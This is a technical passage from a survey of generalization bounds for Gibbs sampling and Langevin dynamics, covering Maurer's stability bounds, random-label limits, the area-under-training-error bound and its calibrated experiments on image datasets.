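The second term is Hoeffding's margin for a predictor chosen in advance, and $\beta/n$ is the amount added because the predictor is chosen using the data. At $n=10{,}000$, $\delta=0.01$ and $\beta=100$, the bound is $0.010+0.015=0.025$, while the 2020 bound is 0.116. The form before the last simplification gives 0.021. At $\delta=10^{-6}$, the bound rises to 0.036 and the 2020 bound to 0.21. Maurer reports that he could not find this simple inequality in the literature.

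The bound does not depend on the prior or the number of predictors, which affect only the training error that the learner reaches at a given $\beta$. For $K=1000$ predictors with equal prior weight, the loss of fit $\ln K/\beta$ and the gap term $\beta/n$ balance at $\beta=263$, where both are about 0.026.

Uniform stability would give a far weaker result for the same learner. The learner's loss, averaged over the draw, is uniformly stable with $\gamma\le\beta/n$, which is 0.01 at $\beta=100$, and the 2002 bound on the gap is then 3.1. The lower bounds of 2026 also show that $\gamma$ must be multiplied by $\ln(1/\delta)$ for uniformly stable learners in general. The term $\beta/n$ has no such factor because limiting the change in the log density is a much stronger condition than limiting the change in the loss.

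The method also lets one combine learners. If two Hamiltonians change by at most $c_1$ and $c_2$ when one data point changes, their sum changes by at most $c_1+c_2$. A term that does not depend on the data, such as a penalty on the computing time of $h$, adds nothing to the bound. Subtracting $a$ times the sample variance of the losses, which favours predictors with steady performance, raises $c$ from $\beta/n$ to at most $(\beta+a)/n$.

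Unbounded losses are possible if they are sub-Gaussian. If the loss of every predictor has sub-Gaussian parameter at most $\rho$, a single draw from the Gibbs distribution satisfies

$$\Delta(h,S)\le\frac{2\rho^2\beta}n+\rho\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}n}.$$

With $\rho=1$ this is 0.050 in the standard setting. A second version has larger constants but multiplies the whole bound by the parameter of the drawn predictor, which can be much smaller than $\rho$.

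### Small variance and small training error

A Bernstein-type version requires different bounds for the gap and for the log density. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the logarithm of the exponential moment for a fixed $h$ is at most

$$\frac12\ln E_S\big[e^{2F(h,S)}\big]+\frac12\ln E_S\big[e^{2(\Lambda(h,S)-\bar\Lambda(h))}\big].$$

The second term is at most $nc^2$, again by the bounded-difference moment bound. For $F$, Maurer takes

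$$F(h,S)=s_h\,\Delta(h,S)-\frac{s_h^2}{1-s_h/n}\cdot\frac{v(h)}n,$$

where $v(h)$ is the variance of the loss of $h$ on new data. A Bernstein-type estimate shows that the first term is then at most zero. Since $h$ is fixed at this point in the argument, the number $s_h$ may differ from one predictor to the next, and one can choose the best value for each variance. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the result is

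$$\Delta(h,S)\le2\sqrt{v(h)\,a}+a,\qquad a=c^2+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}n.$$

The bound uses the loss variance of the predictor drawn, whereas Bousquet's inequality uses the largest variance in the class. In the standard setting with $\beta=100$, $a$ is 0.00056. If the drawn predictor has a loss variance of 0.01, its gap is at most 0.0053, compared with at most 0.0032 for a predictor chosen in advance.

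The variance is usually unknown, but for losses between 0 and 1 it is at most the true risk. Substituting the true risk and solving for it gives

$$\Delta(h,S)\le2\sqrt{\hat R(h)\,a}+5a,$$

which one can compute from the sample. The bound is 0.0028 for a predictor without training errors and 0.0075 for one with a training error of 1%. If $\beta$ is at most $\sqrt n$, then $c^2\le1/n$, and the gap of a predictor with zero training error shrinks like $1/n$.

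At this sample size the gain over the privacy argument is small. Solving the kl inequality exactly, without Pinsker's inequality, gives slightly better values: 0.0016 for zero training error and 0.0067 for 1%. But the kl inequality concerns the mean over draws and contains $\ln\sqrt n$, which the new bound lacks.

### Noise added to a stable algorithm

The same method applies when a learner first computes a parameter vector $A(S)$ with an ordinary algorithm and then adds random noise to it. The sensitivity coefficient $c_A$ measures stability here. It is the largest distance $A(S)$ can move when one observation changes. For training with a convex $L$-Lipschitz loss and a penalty of strength $\lambda$, $c_A$ is at most $2L/(\lambda n)$, as in the section on first uses. Noise also makes the zero-one loss tractable, because a small shift in $A(S)$ then changes the probability of each prediction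 only slightly.

Rivasplata, Parrado-Hernández and colleagues (2018), in *PAC-Bayes bounds for stable algorithms with instance-dependent priors*, added Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate. As prior they took a Gaussian with the same $\sigma$ and its centre at the mean output $E[A(S)]$. Nobody knows this centre, but it does not depend on the sample, and the divergence between the two Gaussians is simply

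$$\frac{\|A(S)-E[A(S)]\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The mean length of $A(S)-E[A(S)]$ is at most $c_A\sqrt n$, and replacing one observation changes this length by at most $c_A$. McDiarmid's inequality therefore bounds the distance by $c_A\sqrt n\,\big(1+\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2}\big)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Inserting this in a PAC-Bayes theorem gives, with probability at least $1-2\delta$,

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R(Q_S)\|R(Q_S)\big)\le\frac{c_A^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac12\ln\tfrac1\delta}\Big)^2+\frac1n\ln\frac{n+1}\delta,$$

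whenever the training error is below the true risk.

With $L=1$, $\lambda=1$ and $n=10{,}000$, $c_A$ is at most 0.0002, and the output lies within 0.053 of its mean with probability 0.995. For $\sigma=0.07$ the divergence is at most 0.28, whereas a prior centred at the origin would give 26 for an output of length 0.5. The mean gap is then at most 0.027 with 99% confidence. Reducing the noise to $\sigma=0.01$ raises this bound to 0.038. In 2018 Rivasplata and colleagues described their bound as apparently the first based on stability to have non-trivial numerical values.

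For a single draw, Maurer considers noise whose density at $w$ is proportional to $e^{-\|w-A(S)\|/\tau}$. By the triangle inequality, the Hamiltonian $\|w-A(S)\|/\tau$ changes by at most $c=c_A/\tau$, so all the results for the Gibbs algorithm hold with $c_A/\tau$ in place of $\beta/n$. In the example, $\tau=0.02$ gives $c=0.01$ and the same bound of 0.025 as before. The drawback is that the noise grows with the number of parameters $d$. For an input $x$ of length 1, it gives the prediction $w\cdot x$ a standard deviation of $\tau\sqrt{d+1}$, which is 0.2 for 100 parameters and 2 for 10,000. The results for the Gibbs algorithm also extend to noise with density proportional to $e^{-g(w-A(S))}$ for any non-negative Lipschitz function $g$.

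Gaussian noise adds a standard deviation of $\sigma$ to the prediction in any dimension. But its Hamiltonian, $-\|w-A(S)\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$, has no finite $c$, because the square changes by more the farther $w$ lies from $A(S)$. The proof instead takes the Gaussian around $E[A(S)]$ as the reference distribution and again uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. One factor contains only the gap of a fixed predictor. The other, after integrating over the noise, is the square root of

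$$E\left[\exp\Big(\frac3{\sigma^2}\big\|A(S)-E[A(S)]\big\|^2\Big)\right].$$

The squared distance in this exponent bounds its own fluctuations. The squares of the drops that single replacements can cause add up to at most $4nc_A^2$ times the squared distance itself. The self-bounding argument that Maurer used in 2017 for the sum of conditional variances therefore applies here as well. It requires that

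$$12\,n\,c_A^2\le\sigma^2.$$

Let $\mathcal V(A)=E\|A(S)-E[A(S)]\|^2$ be the variance of the output. Under this condition, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sample and the noise,

$$\Delta(h,S)\le\sqrt{\frac{3\mathcal V(A)/\sigma^2+\ln(1/\delta)}n}.$$

The variance $\mathcal V(A)$ never exceeds $nc_A^2$ and can be much smaller, since $c_A$ describes the worst sample and $\mathcal V(A)$ describes a typical one. Maurer presents this as an advantage over the 2018 bound. It has little effect on the bound's value, however, because the condition already limits $3\mathcal V(A)/\sigma^2$ to at most 1/4, while $\ln(1/\delta)$ is 4.6 at $\delta=0.01$. In the standard setting, the bound lies between 0.0215 and 0.0220 whatever the value of $\mathcal V(A)$. A Bernstein-type version gives 0.0049 if the loss of the drawn predictor has a variance of 0.01.

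The condition on the noise matters more. For regularised learning with $L=1$, it requires $\sigma$ to be at least $6.9/(\lambda\sqrt n)$. At $n=10{,}000$ this minimum is 0.07 for $\lambda=1$. For $\lambda=0.02$, the value that gave the best guarantee on the mean excess risk when parameters had length at most 1, it is 3.5, which would be enough noise to overwhelm the prediction.

For a loss that is Lipschitz in the prediction, noise brings no clear gain even at $\lambda=1$. With $\sigma=0.07$, noise can raise the expected loss by up to 0.055, and the gap is at most 0.022. The total of 0.077 is about the same as the 0.076 that the 2002 bound gives for the same algorithm without noise. The 2018 bound gives a smaller total, with 0.038 for the mean gap and at most 0.008 of extra loss at $\sigma=0.01$, but only for a learner that draws new noise for every prediction. No such comparison is possible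 for the zero-one loss, because the noiseless bounds do not apply to it.

### Using these distributions as priors

The quantity that the method bounds, the mean of $e^{s\Delta}$ under $Q_S$, is the number $\xi$ of the PAC-Bayes theorem with $Q_S$ as its own data-dependent prior. Any of these randomised learners can therefore supply a prior for a different distribution $P$ that someone obtains from the same sample. For Gaussian noise under the same condition, with $n>8$, the mean of $\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(h)\|R(h))$ over $h$ drawn from $P$ is at most

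$$\frac{2D(P\|Q_S)+6\mathcal V(A)/\sigma^2+\ln(2\sqrt n)+2\ln(1/\delta)}n$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $P$ at once.

For example, one could train with $\lambda=1$, add noise with $\sigma=0.07$ to define the prior, and then continue training by any method, even an unstable one. If the final parameters lie at distance 0.1 from the regularised solution and receive the same noise, the divergence is 1.0 and the mean gap is at most 0.029. At distance 1, the divergence is 102 and the bound is 0.105. The only requirement on the prior is that the final parameters stay close to it.

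To bound the gap itself instead of the kl divergence, one must choose $s$ before seeing the data, but the best $s$ depends on $D(P\|Q_S)$. Maurer handles this with a model selection lemma that covers all values of the divergence at once and makes the constants slightly larger.

### The limit at β = n

A class that contains every possible labelling shows how close these bounds are to the truth. Let the prior choose each label by a fair coin toss, and let the population be so large that no input occurs twice in the sample. Under the Gibbs distribution the labels remain independent, and $h$ is wrong on a given training observation with probability $1/(1+e^{\beta/n})$. On new inputs it is wrong half the time. The mean gap is therefore

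$$\frac12-\frac1{1+e^{\beta/n}}=\frac12\tanh\frac\beta{2n},$$

which is close to $\beta/(4n)$ for small $\beta$. No bound that depends only on $\beta$, $n$ and $\delta$ can improve on the order $\beta/n$.

The table lists the bounds on the gap for $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$. Its last row contains the true 99% margin in this example.

| Bound | $\beta=10$ | $\beta=100$ | $\beta=1{,}000$ | $\beta=5{,}000$ | $\beta=10{,}000$ |
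|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prior, single draw | 0.027 | 0.072 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Privacy argument, mean over draws | 0.023 | 0.028 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 1.01 |
| Rivasplata and colleagues, 2020, single draw | 0.080 | 0.116 | 0.48 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| Maurer, 2024, single draw | 0.016 | 0.025 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 1.02 |
| True margin, every labelling possible | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.037 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

For losses between 0 and 1, Maurer's main bound is vacuous at $\beta=n$, because its term $\beta/n$ equals 1. The version with the variance contains $\beta^2/n^2$ and becomes vacuous at the same point. The version with the training error contains $5\beta^2/n^2$ and is already vacuous at $\beta=0.45\,n$. The plain bound with a fixed prior is smaller than Maurer's beyond $\beta=n/2$, but at $\beta=n$ it still allows a generalisation gap of 0.71, while tossing a coin gives an error of only 0.5. Solving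 the kl inequality of the privacy argument exactly does not help much either, since at $\beta=n$ it allows a true error of up to 0.87 for a learner with no training errors.

Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2026), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, attribute the failure to the fact that these bounds hold equally for data with random labels. In the example, the formula for the training error is the same whether the labels follow a rule or are random. A training error of 1% requires $\beta = 4.6\,n$, and with random labels the true error is still 0.5. Any bound that uses only $\beta$, $n$, $\delta$ and the final training error must allow for this case, so it cannot guarantee a low true error for a learner that reaches 1% at the same $\beta$ on data with a real pattern. In 2024 Maurer thought it unlikely that his method could cover $\beta>n$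 without very strong and unnatural assumptions.

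## Gibbs sampling that fits random labels, 2017 to 2026

Random labels are a problem for every bound that relies on worst-case sensitivity, not only for the Gibbs bounds at $\beta\ge n$. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image classifiers on true labels and then, with the same settings, on random ones. On CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes), a network with 1.6 million parameters reached 100% training accuracy both times. Its accuracy on new images was 86% after training on true labels and 9.8%, no better than guessing, after random ones. Another network fitted 95% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories without the usual regularisers, and about 90% with them.

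The same algorithm on the same images had a generalisation gap of 0.14 with the true labels and 0.90 with random labels. Zhang and colleagues point out that uniform stability cannot explain the difference, because it is a property of the algorithm and does not depend on the labels.

### Guarantees that hold for every distribution

No refinement of the stability bounds or of the $\beta/n$ bound can give a useful guarantee for an algorithm that fits random labels. Suppose that an algorithm's gap is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every distribution of the data. If the labels are fair coin tosses, every predictor has a true risk of exactly 1/2, so the training error is at least $1/2-\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. If the algorithm reaches a training error of 1% on such labels, $\varepsilon$ must be at least 0.49. Since $\varepsilon$ is the same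 for all distributions, the bound for true labels is also at least 0.49.

Uniform stability bounds the mean gap by $\gamma$ for every distribution, so a learner that fits random labels to within 1% has $\gamma\ge0.49$ for the zero-one loss averaged over its own randomness. Removing logarithms or factors of $\sqrt n$ from the bound makes no difference when $\gamma$ is this large. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes the same reasoning for model classes. If the networks effectively came from a simple class, their training error on random labels would be high, but it is close to zero.

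The argument leaves room for a bound that depends on the sample. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) relate this to the "no free lunch" theorems, which rely on the fact that, among all functions that agree with the training labels, every possible label of an unseen input occurs equally often. A small class can protect against overfitting but may not fit the data at all. A class that contains every function, combined with a preference for some of them, can always fit the data, but it generalises only if the preference suits the problem. The Gibbs algorithm with a rich class works this way, with the prior expressing the preference. A useful bound for it should be small when the sample agrees with the prior and large otherwise.

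### The area under the training-error curve

Maurer and colleagues obtained such a bound by computing the density of the Gibbs distribution from training errors. Fix the sample, and let $\hat R(G_u)$ be the mean training error of a predictor drawn at inverse temperature $u$. Differentiating the partition function $Z_\beta=\int e^{-\beta\hat R(h)}d\pi(h)$ gives

$$-\frac{d}{d\beta}\ln Z_\beta=\frac1{Z_\beta}\int\hat R(h)\,e^{-\beta\hat R(h)}\,d\pi(h)=\hat R(G_\beta).$$

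The same derivative led to the Herbst identity in the entropy method, except that there the samples were random and here the predictors are. Since $Z_0=1$, integration gives $-\ln Z_\beta=\int_0^\beta\hat R(G_u)\,du$. The log density of the Gibbs distribution relative to its prior is $-\beta\hat R(h)-\ln Z_\beta$, and therefore

$$A:=\ln\frac{dG_\beta}{d\pi}(h)=\int_0^\beta\big(\hat R(G_u)-\hat R(h)\big)\,du.$$

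Differentiating again shows that the slope of the curve $\hat R(G_u)$ is minus the variance of the training error under $G_u$, so the curve never rises. If the drawn predictor $h$ has no training errors, $A$ is the area under the curve between 0 and $\beta$. Otherwise, $A$ is that area minus the area of a rectangle of width $\beta$ and height $\hat R(h)$. Averaging $A$ over the draw of $h$ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(G_\beta\|\pi)$.

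The PAC-Bayes theorem with a fixed prior turns the area into a bound. Take $F=n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(h)\|R(h))$. For every fixed $h$ and $n\ge8$, the mean of $e^F$ over samples is at most $2\sqrt n$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sample and the draw,

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R(h)\|R(h)\big)\le B,\qquad B=\frac{A+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}n,$$

which implies

$$R(h)\le\hat R(h)+\sqrt{2\hat R(h)B}+2B.$$

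For a predictor without training errors the bound is

$$R(h)\le\frac{2\big(A+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)\big)}n.$$

With $n=2{,}000$, $A=100$ and $\delta=0.01$, the logarithm is 9.1 and the true error is at most 0.11. Solving the kl inequality exactly gives a tighter bound of $1-e^{-B}$, or 0.053.

Concentration enters this proof only through the factor $2\sqrt n$, which concerns a predictor fixed in advance. The log density measures how strongly the learned distribution depends on the sample, and the proof does not use the effect of changing one observation. The bounds of the previous section replace the log density, or its change when one observation changes, with a worst-case limit. The new bound uses the log density's value on the actual sample, so it can differ between true and random labels.

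To see how large the difference can be, suppose half of the prior's weight is spread evenly over 1,000 simple rules, and the other half is on predictors that label each input by a fair coin toss. There are 2,000 observations, all with different inputs. If $p_0$ is the prior weight of the predictors that make no training errors, then $Z_\beta\ge p_0$, so the area for such a predictor is at most $\ln(1/p_0)$.

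- Suppose one of the rules is right about every observation and the others do no better than chance. Then $p_0$ is at least 1/2,000 and $A$ is at most 7.6. The mean training error drops from 1/2 to nearly zero around $\beta=14$, and the exact bound on the true error is 0.008.
- If the labels are random, only the coin-tossing half of the prior can fit them, with probability $2^{-2000}$. The mean training error is still 0.27 at $\beta=2{,}000$. At very large $\beta$ the area is about 1,387, and the exact bound is 0.502, just above the true error of 0.5.

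With both true and random labels, the training error is practically zero at large $\beta$ (low temperature). The curves differ only at small $\beta$ (high temperature), but the difference there is large. Maurer and colleagues conclude that small training errors at high temperature already indicate good generalisation at low temperature.

Physicists have long known the integral formula. Ujváry, Flamich and colleagues (2023) had already used it in *Estimating optimal PAC-Bayes bounds with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, which Maurer and colleagues found only after submitting their own paper. Ujváry and colleagues wanted to know how much looser a PAC-Bayes bound becomes when the learned distribution is restricted to Gaussians with independent coordinates. They kept $\beta=n$ and trained small networks on the MNIST handwritten digits. When the task was to separate even digits from odd ones using 60,000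 images, the Gibbs distribution had a test error of 4.2% and a bound of 10.8% at 95% confidence, while the Gaussian had 9.3% and 16.4%. The Gibbs figures assume that the samples are independent and come from the right distribution, which nobody can fully verify.

### Bounds that hold throughout noisy training

Langevin dynamics, a form of noisy gradient descent, approaches a Gibbs distribution. It moves the parameters $\theta$ continuously against the gradient of the training loss and adds random noise:

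$$d\theta_t=-\Big(\nabla\hat R(\theta_t)+\frac{\theta_t}{\beta\sigma^2}\Big)dt+\sqrt{\frac2\beta}\,dB_t,$$

where $B_t$ is Brownian motion. Its stationary distribution is $G_\beta$ with a Gaussian prior of standard deviation $\sigma$. The second term in the bracket is a weak pull towards zero.

The bound by Harel and colleagues, mentioned in the previous section, rests on a generalised second law of thermodynamics. Let $\nu_t$ be the distribution of the parameters at time $t$, in any Markov process whose transition rule does not change over time. Then $D(\nu_t\|G)$ never increases if $G$ is a stationary distribution of the process. The reason is that the process applies the same random step to $\nu_t$ and to $G$, which leaves $G$ unchanged and cannot make the two easier to tell apart. If training starts from the prior $\pi$ and $G=G_\beta$, then

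$$D(\nu_t\|\pi)=D(\nu_t\|G_\beta)-\beta\hat R(\nu_t)-\ln Z_\beta$$

$$\le D(\pi\|G_\beta)-\beta\hat R(\nu_t)-\ln Z_\beta=\beta\big(\hat R(\pi)-\hat R(\nu_t)\big).$$

The partition function cancels in the last step, because $D(\pi\|G_\beta)=\beta\hat R(\pi)+\ln Z_\beta$. Inserting the result in a PAC-Bayes theorem bounds the mean gap at any time by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\beta\hat R(\pi)+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

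The bound holds even if the process is far from its stationary distribution, and the number of parameters does not appear in it. The training loss may differ from the error whose generalisation gap is bounded. Harel and colleagues also show that bounding the divergences from the prior only at the start and in the limit would not be enough, because the process could still overfit in between.

The random-label argument applies to this bound. With an initial loss of 0.69, the cross-entropy of a coin-toss prediction, the bound is 0.59 at $\beta=n$. Harel and colleagues see it as an advantage that noise strong enough for a useful guarantee keeps the training error high on unlearnable data, because the training error is then not misleading. On learnable data, the noise can increase the test error only slightly. In their experiment on MNIST digits split into two groups, noisy training at $\beta=0.15\,n$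 gave training and test errors of about 5%, with a bound of 0.23 on the gap. Training without noise gave a test error of 2.3%. How much noise training can tolerate in general is a separate question. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) applies the second law to the convergence of training.

Maurer and colleagues extended the argument to larger $\beta$ by using the convergence that Harel and colleagues had not needed. Let $q_t=D(\nu_t\|G_\beta)/D(\pi\|G_\beta)$ be the fraction of the initial divergence that remains at time $t$. By the second law it never exceeds 1 and never increases. The same calculation gives

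$$D(\nu_t\|\pi)\le q_t\,\beta\hat R(\pi)+(1-q_t)\int_0^\beta\hat R(G_u)\,du.$$

The bound goes from Harel and colleagues' bound at $q_t=1$ to the area at $q_t=0$. If $n=2{,}000$, $\beta=20{,}000$, the initial loss is 0.5 and the area is 100, the bound on the divergence is 10,000 at the start of training and 199 when 1% of the initial divergence remains. For Langevin dynamics, $q_t$ is at most $e^{-2\alpha t/\beta}$ if $G_\beta$ satisfies a logarithmic Sobolev inequality with constant $\alpha$. Such an inequality holds for bounded losses with a Gaussian prior, but $\alpha$ decreases as $\beta$ grows.

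### Conditions for approximate samplers

A computer has to take steps of finite length $\eta$. This gives the unadjusted Langevin algorithm, or stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics if each step uses only a small batch of the data. Both converge to a distribution that differs somewhat from $G_\beta$. One also has to replace the integral by a sum over a grid $0=\beta_0<\dots<\beta_K=\beta$, with a sampler's output $\nu_k$ at each $\beta_k$. If the final distribution is $\nu$, then

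$$D(\nu\|\pi)\le\sum_{k=1}^K(\beta_k-\beta_{k-1})\hat R(\nu_{k-1})-\beta\hat R(\nu)+D(\nu\|G_\beta)+\Delta.$$

Because the curve never rises, the sum can only overestimate the integral if the samplers are exact, and then $\Delta$ is zero. It is also zero if each sampler's mean training error is at least that of the exact distribution. Maurer and colleagues consider this plausible when sampling starts from the prior. Without this assumption, for losses between 0 and $M$,

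$$\Delta\le M\sum_{k=1}^K(\beta_k-\beta_{k-1})\sqrt{\tfrac12D(\nu_{k-1}\|G_{\beta_{k-1}})}.$$

The required accuracy is very high. With $M=1$ and $\beta=64{,}000$, a divergence of 0.01 at every grid point allows $\Delta$ to be 4,500. For 8,000 observations, the bound on the error is then at least 0.43, even with no training errors. The conditions for a single draw are even stricter, because the divergence from $G_\beta$ must be exponentially small in $n$.

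The best guarantees that Maurer and colleagues could apply are far too weak for networks. For their smallest network, which has 392,500 parameters, the theory would require step lengths of the order of $10^{-7}$ even if all unknown constants equalled 1. They used 0.01 and 0.005. *Theoretical guarantees for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (October 2026) proves that the sampler's bias shrinks in proportion to the step length if the errors of the batch gradients have a finite fourth moment. It measures bias in Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. A bound on this distance would control the mean training loss, if the loss is Lipschitz, and hence $\Delta$, but it would not control the term $D(\nu\|G_\beta)$.

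### The calibration step

Maurer and colleagues therefore replaced the missing error terms with a heuristic. They trained every network twice at each $\beta$, once on the true labels and once on random labels for the same inputs. Let $\bar A$ be the area for the random labels, where the true error in binary classification is known to be 1/2. The calibration factor $r$ is the smallest number for which the bound computed with $r\bar A$ is at least 1/2 at every $\beta$ on the grid. They then used $rA$ as the divergence for the true labels.

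The published figures are therefore not guarantees. In every experiment $r$ was between 0.08 and 0.89, so the calibration always made the bound smaller. The calibration assumes that the sampler distorts the two areas by the same factor, for which Maurer and colleagues sketch an argument only for linear regression at low temperature. It also assumes that the PAC-Bayes bound is tight for random labels, but the theorem implies only that the divergence for random labels is at least large enough to bring the bound to 1/2. If the actual divergence is larger, $r$ is too small, and the bound for the true labels may be too small as well.

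If the prior assigns each label by a fair coin toss, the tightness assumption holds almost exactly. The divergence is then $n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(G_\beta)\|1/2)$, and the bound exceeds 1/2 only because of the small term $\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)/n$. No such calculation exists for neural networks. The main experiments, repeated with ten random seeds, gave factors of $0.75\pm0.02$ and $0.84\pm0.02$. This shows that $r$ is reproducible but does not test either assumption.

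### Experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN

The main experiments ran stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics on 8,000 training images at nine values of $\beta$ from 0 to 64,000 ($8n$). The tasks were to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9 on MNIST and animals from vehicles on CIFAR-10. The prior was Gaussian with standard deviation 5, and $\delta$ was 0.01. The table shows the results for true labels. Errors and bounds are for the mean over draws.

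| Data and network | Factor $r$ | Bound at $\beta=1{,}000$ | Bound at $\beta=64{,}000$ | Test error at $\beta=64{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 0.77 | 0.177 | 0.086 | 0.050 |
| MNIST, three hidden layers of 500 units | 0.26 | 0.235 | 0.131 | 0.055 |
| MNIST, convolutional (LeNet-5) | 0.08 | 0.089 | 0.038 | 0.032 |
| CIFAR-10, two hidden layers of 1,500 units | 0.89 | 0.291 | 0.227 | 0.172 |
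| CIFAR-10, three hidden layers of 1,000 units | 0.24 | 0.364 | 0.281 | 0.178 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional (VGG-16) | 0.18 | 0.233 | 0.203 | 0.090 |

Every bound is above the test error, and most are within a factor of about two of it. On each data set, the bounds put the three networks in the same order as the test errors, even at $\beta=1{,}000$. With random labels, the networks with two hidden layers reached a training error of about 0.1 or less at $\beta=64{,}000$, while the bound stayed above 0.5. The calibration ensures that the bound is correct for random labels, so the evidence for the method comes from the true labels, which played no part in choosing $r$.

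The closest bound, for LeNet-5, depends most on the calibration, which divided the area by about 12. LeNet-5 has only about 100,000 parameters and fitted random labels rather poorly. When the training error on random labels is high, even a small divergence brings the bound to 1/2, so $r$ is small.

Maurer and colleagues report the same pattern on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, again with 8,000 images. They used a network with three hidden layers of 1,000 units ($r=0.14$) and VGG-16 ($r=0.17$). The pattern also held for 2,000 training images with the unadjusted Langevin algorithm, and for two other loss functions.

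On the full ten-class MNIST task, the bound was 0.247 for a fully connected network with a test error of 0.034, and 0.203 for a convolutional network with a test error of 0.018. The smallest earlier bounds for these architectures with a data-independent prior were 0.316 and 0.217, from 2021 work by María Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. Those networks had test errors of 0.092 and 0.051 and needed a special training objective. However, the theorem behind the earlier bounds applies to the trained networks, because the divergence between two Gaussians has an exact formula.

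Maurer and colleagues also trained the six networks in the table by stochastic gradient descent without added noise. The test errors ranged from 0.031 to 0.142, each below the corresponding bound. They suggest that the bounds may extend to this algorithm as the zero-temperature limit, but call this evidence preliminary. No theorem covers this extension, since the area is not defined for a single deterministic output.
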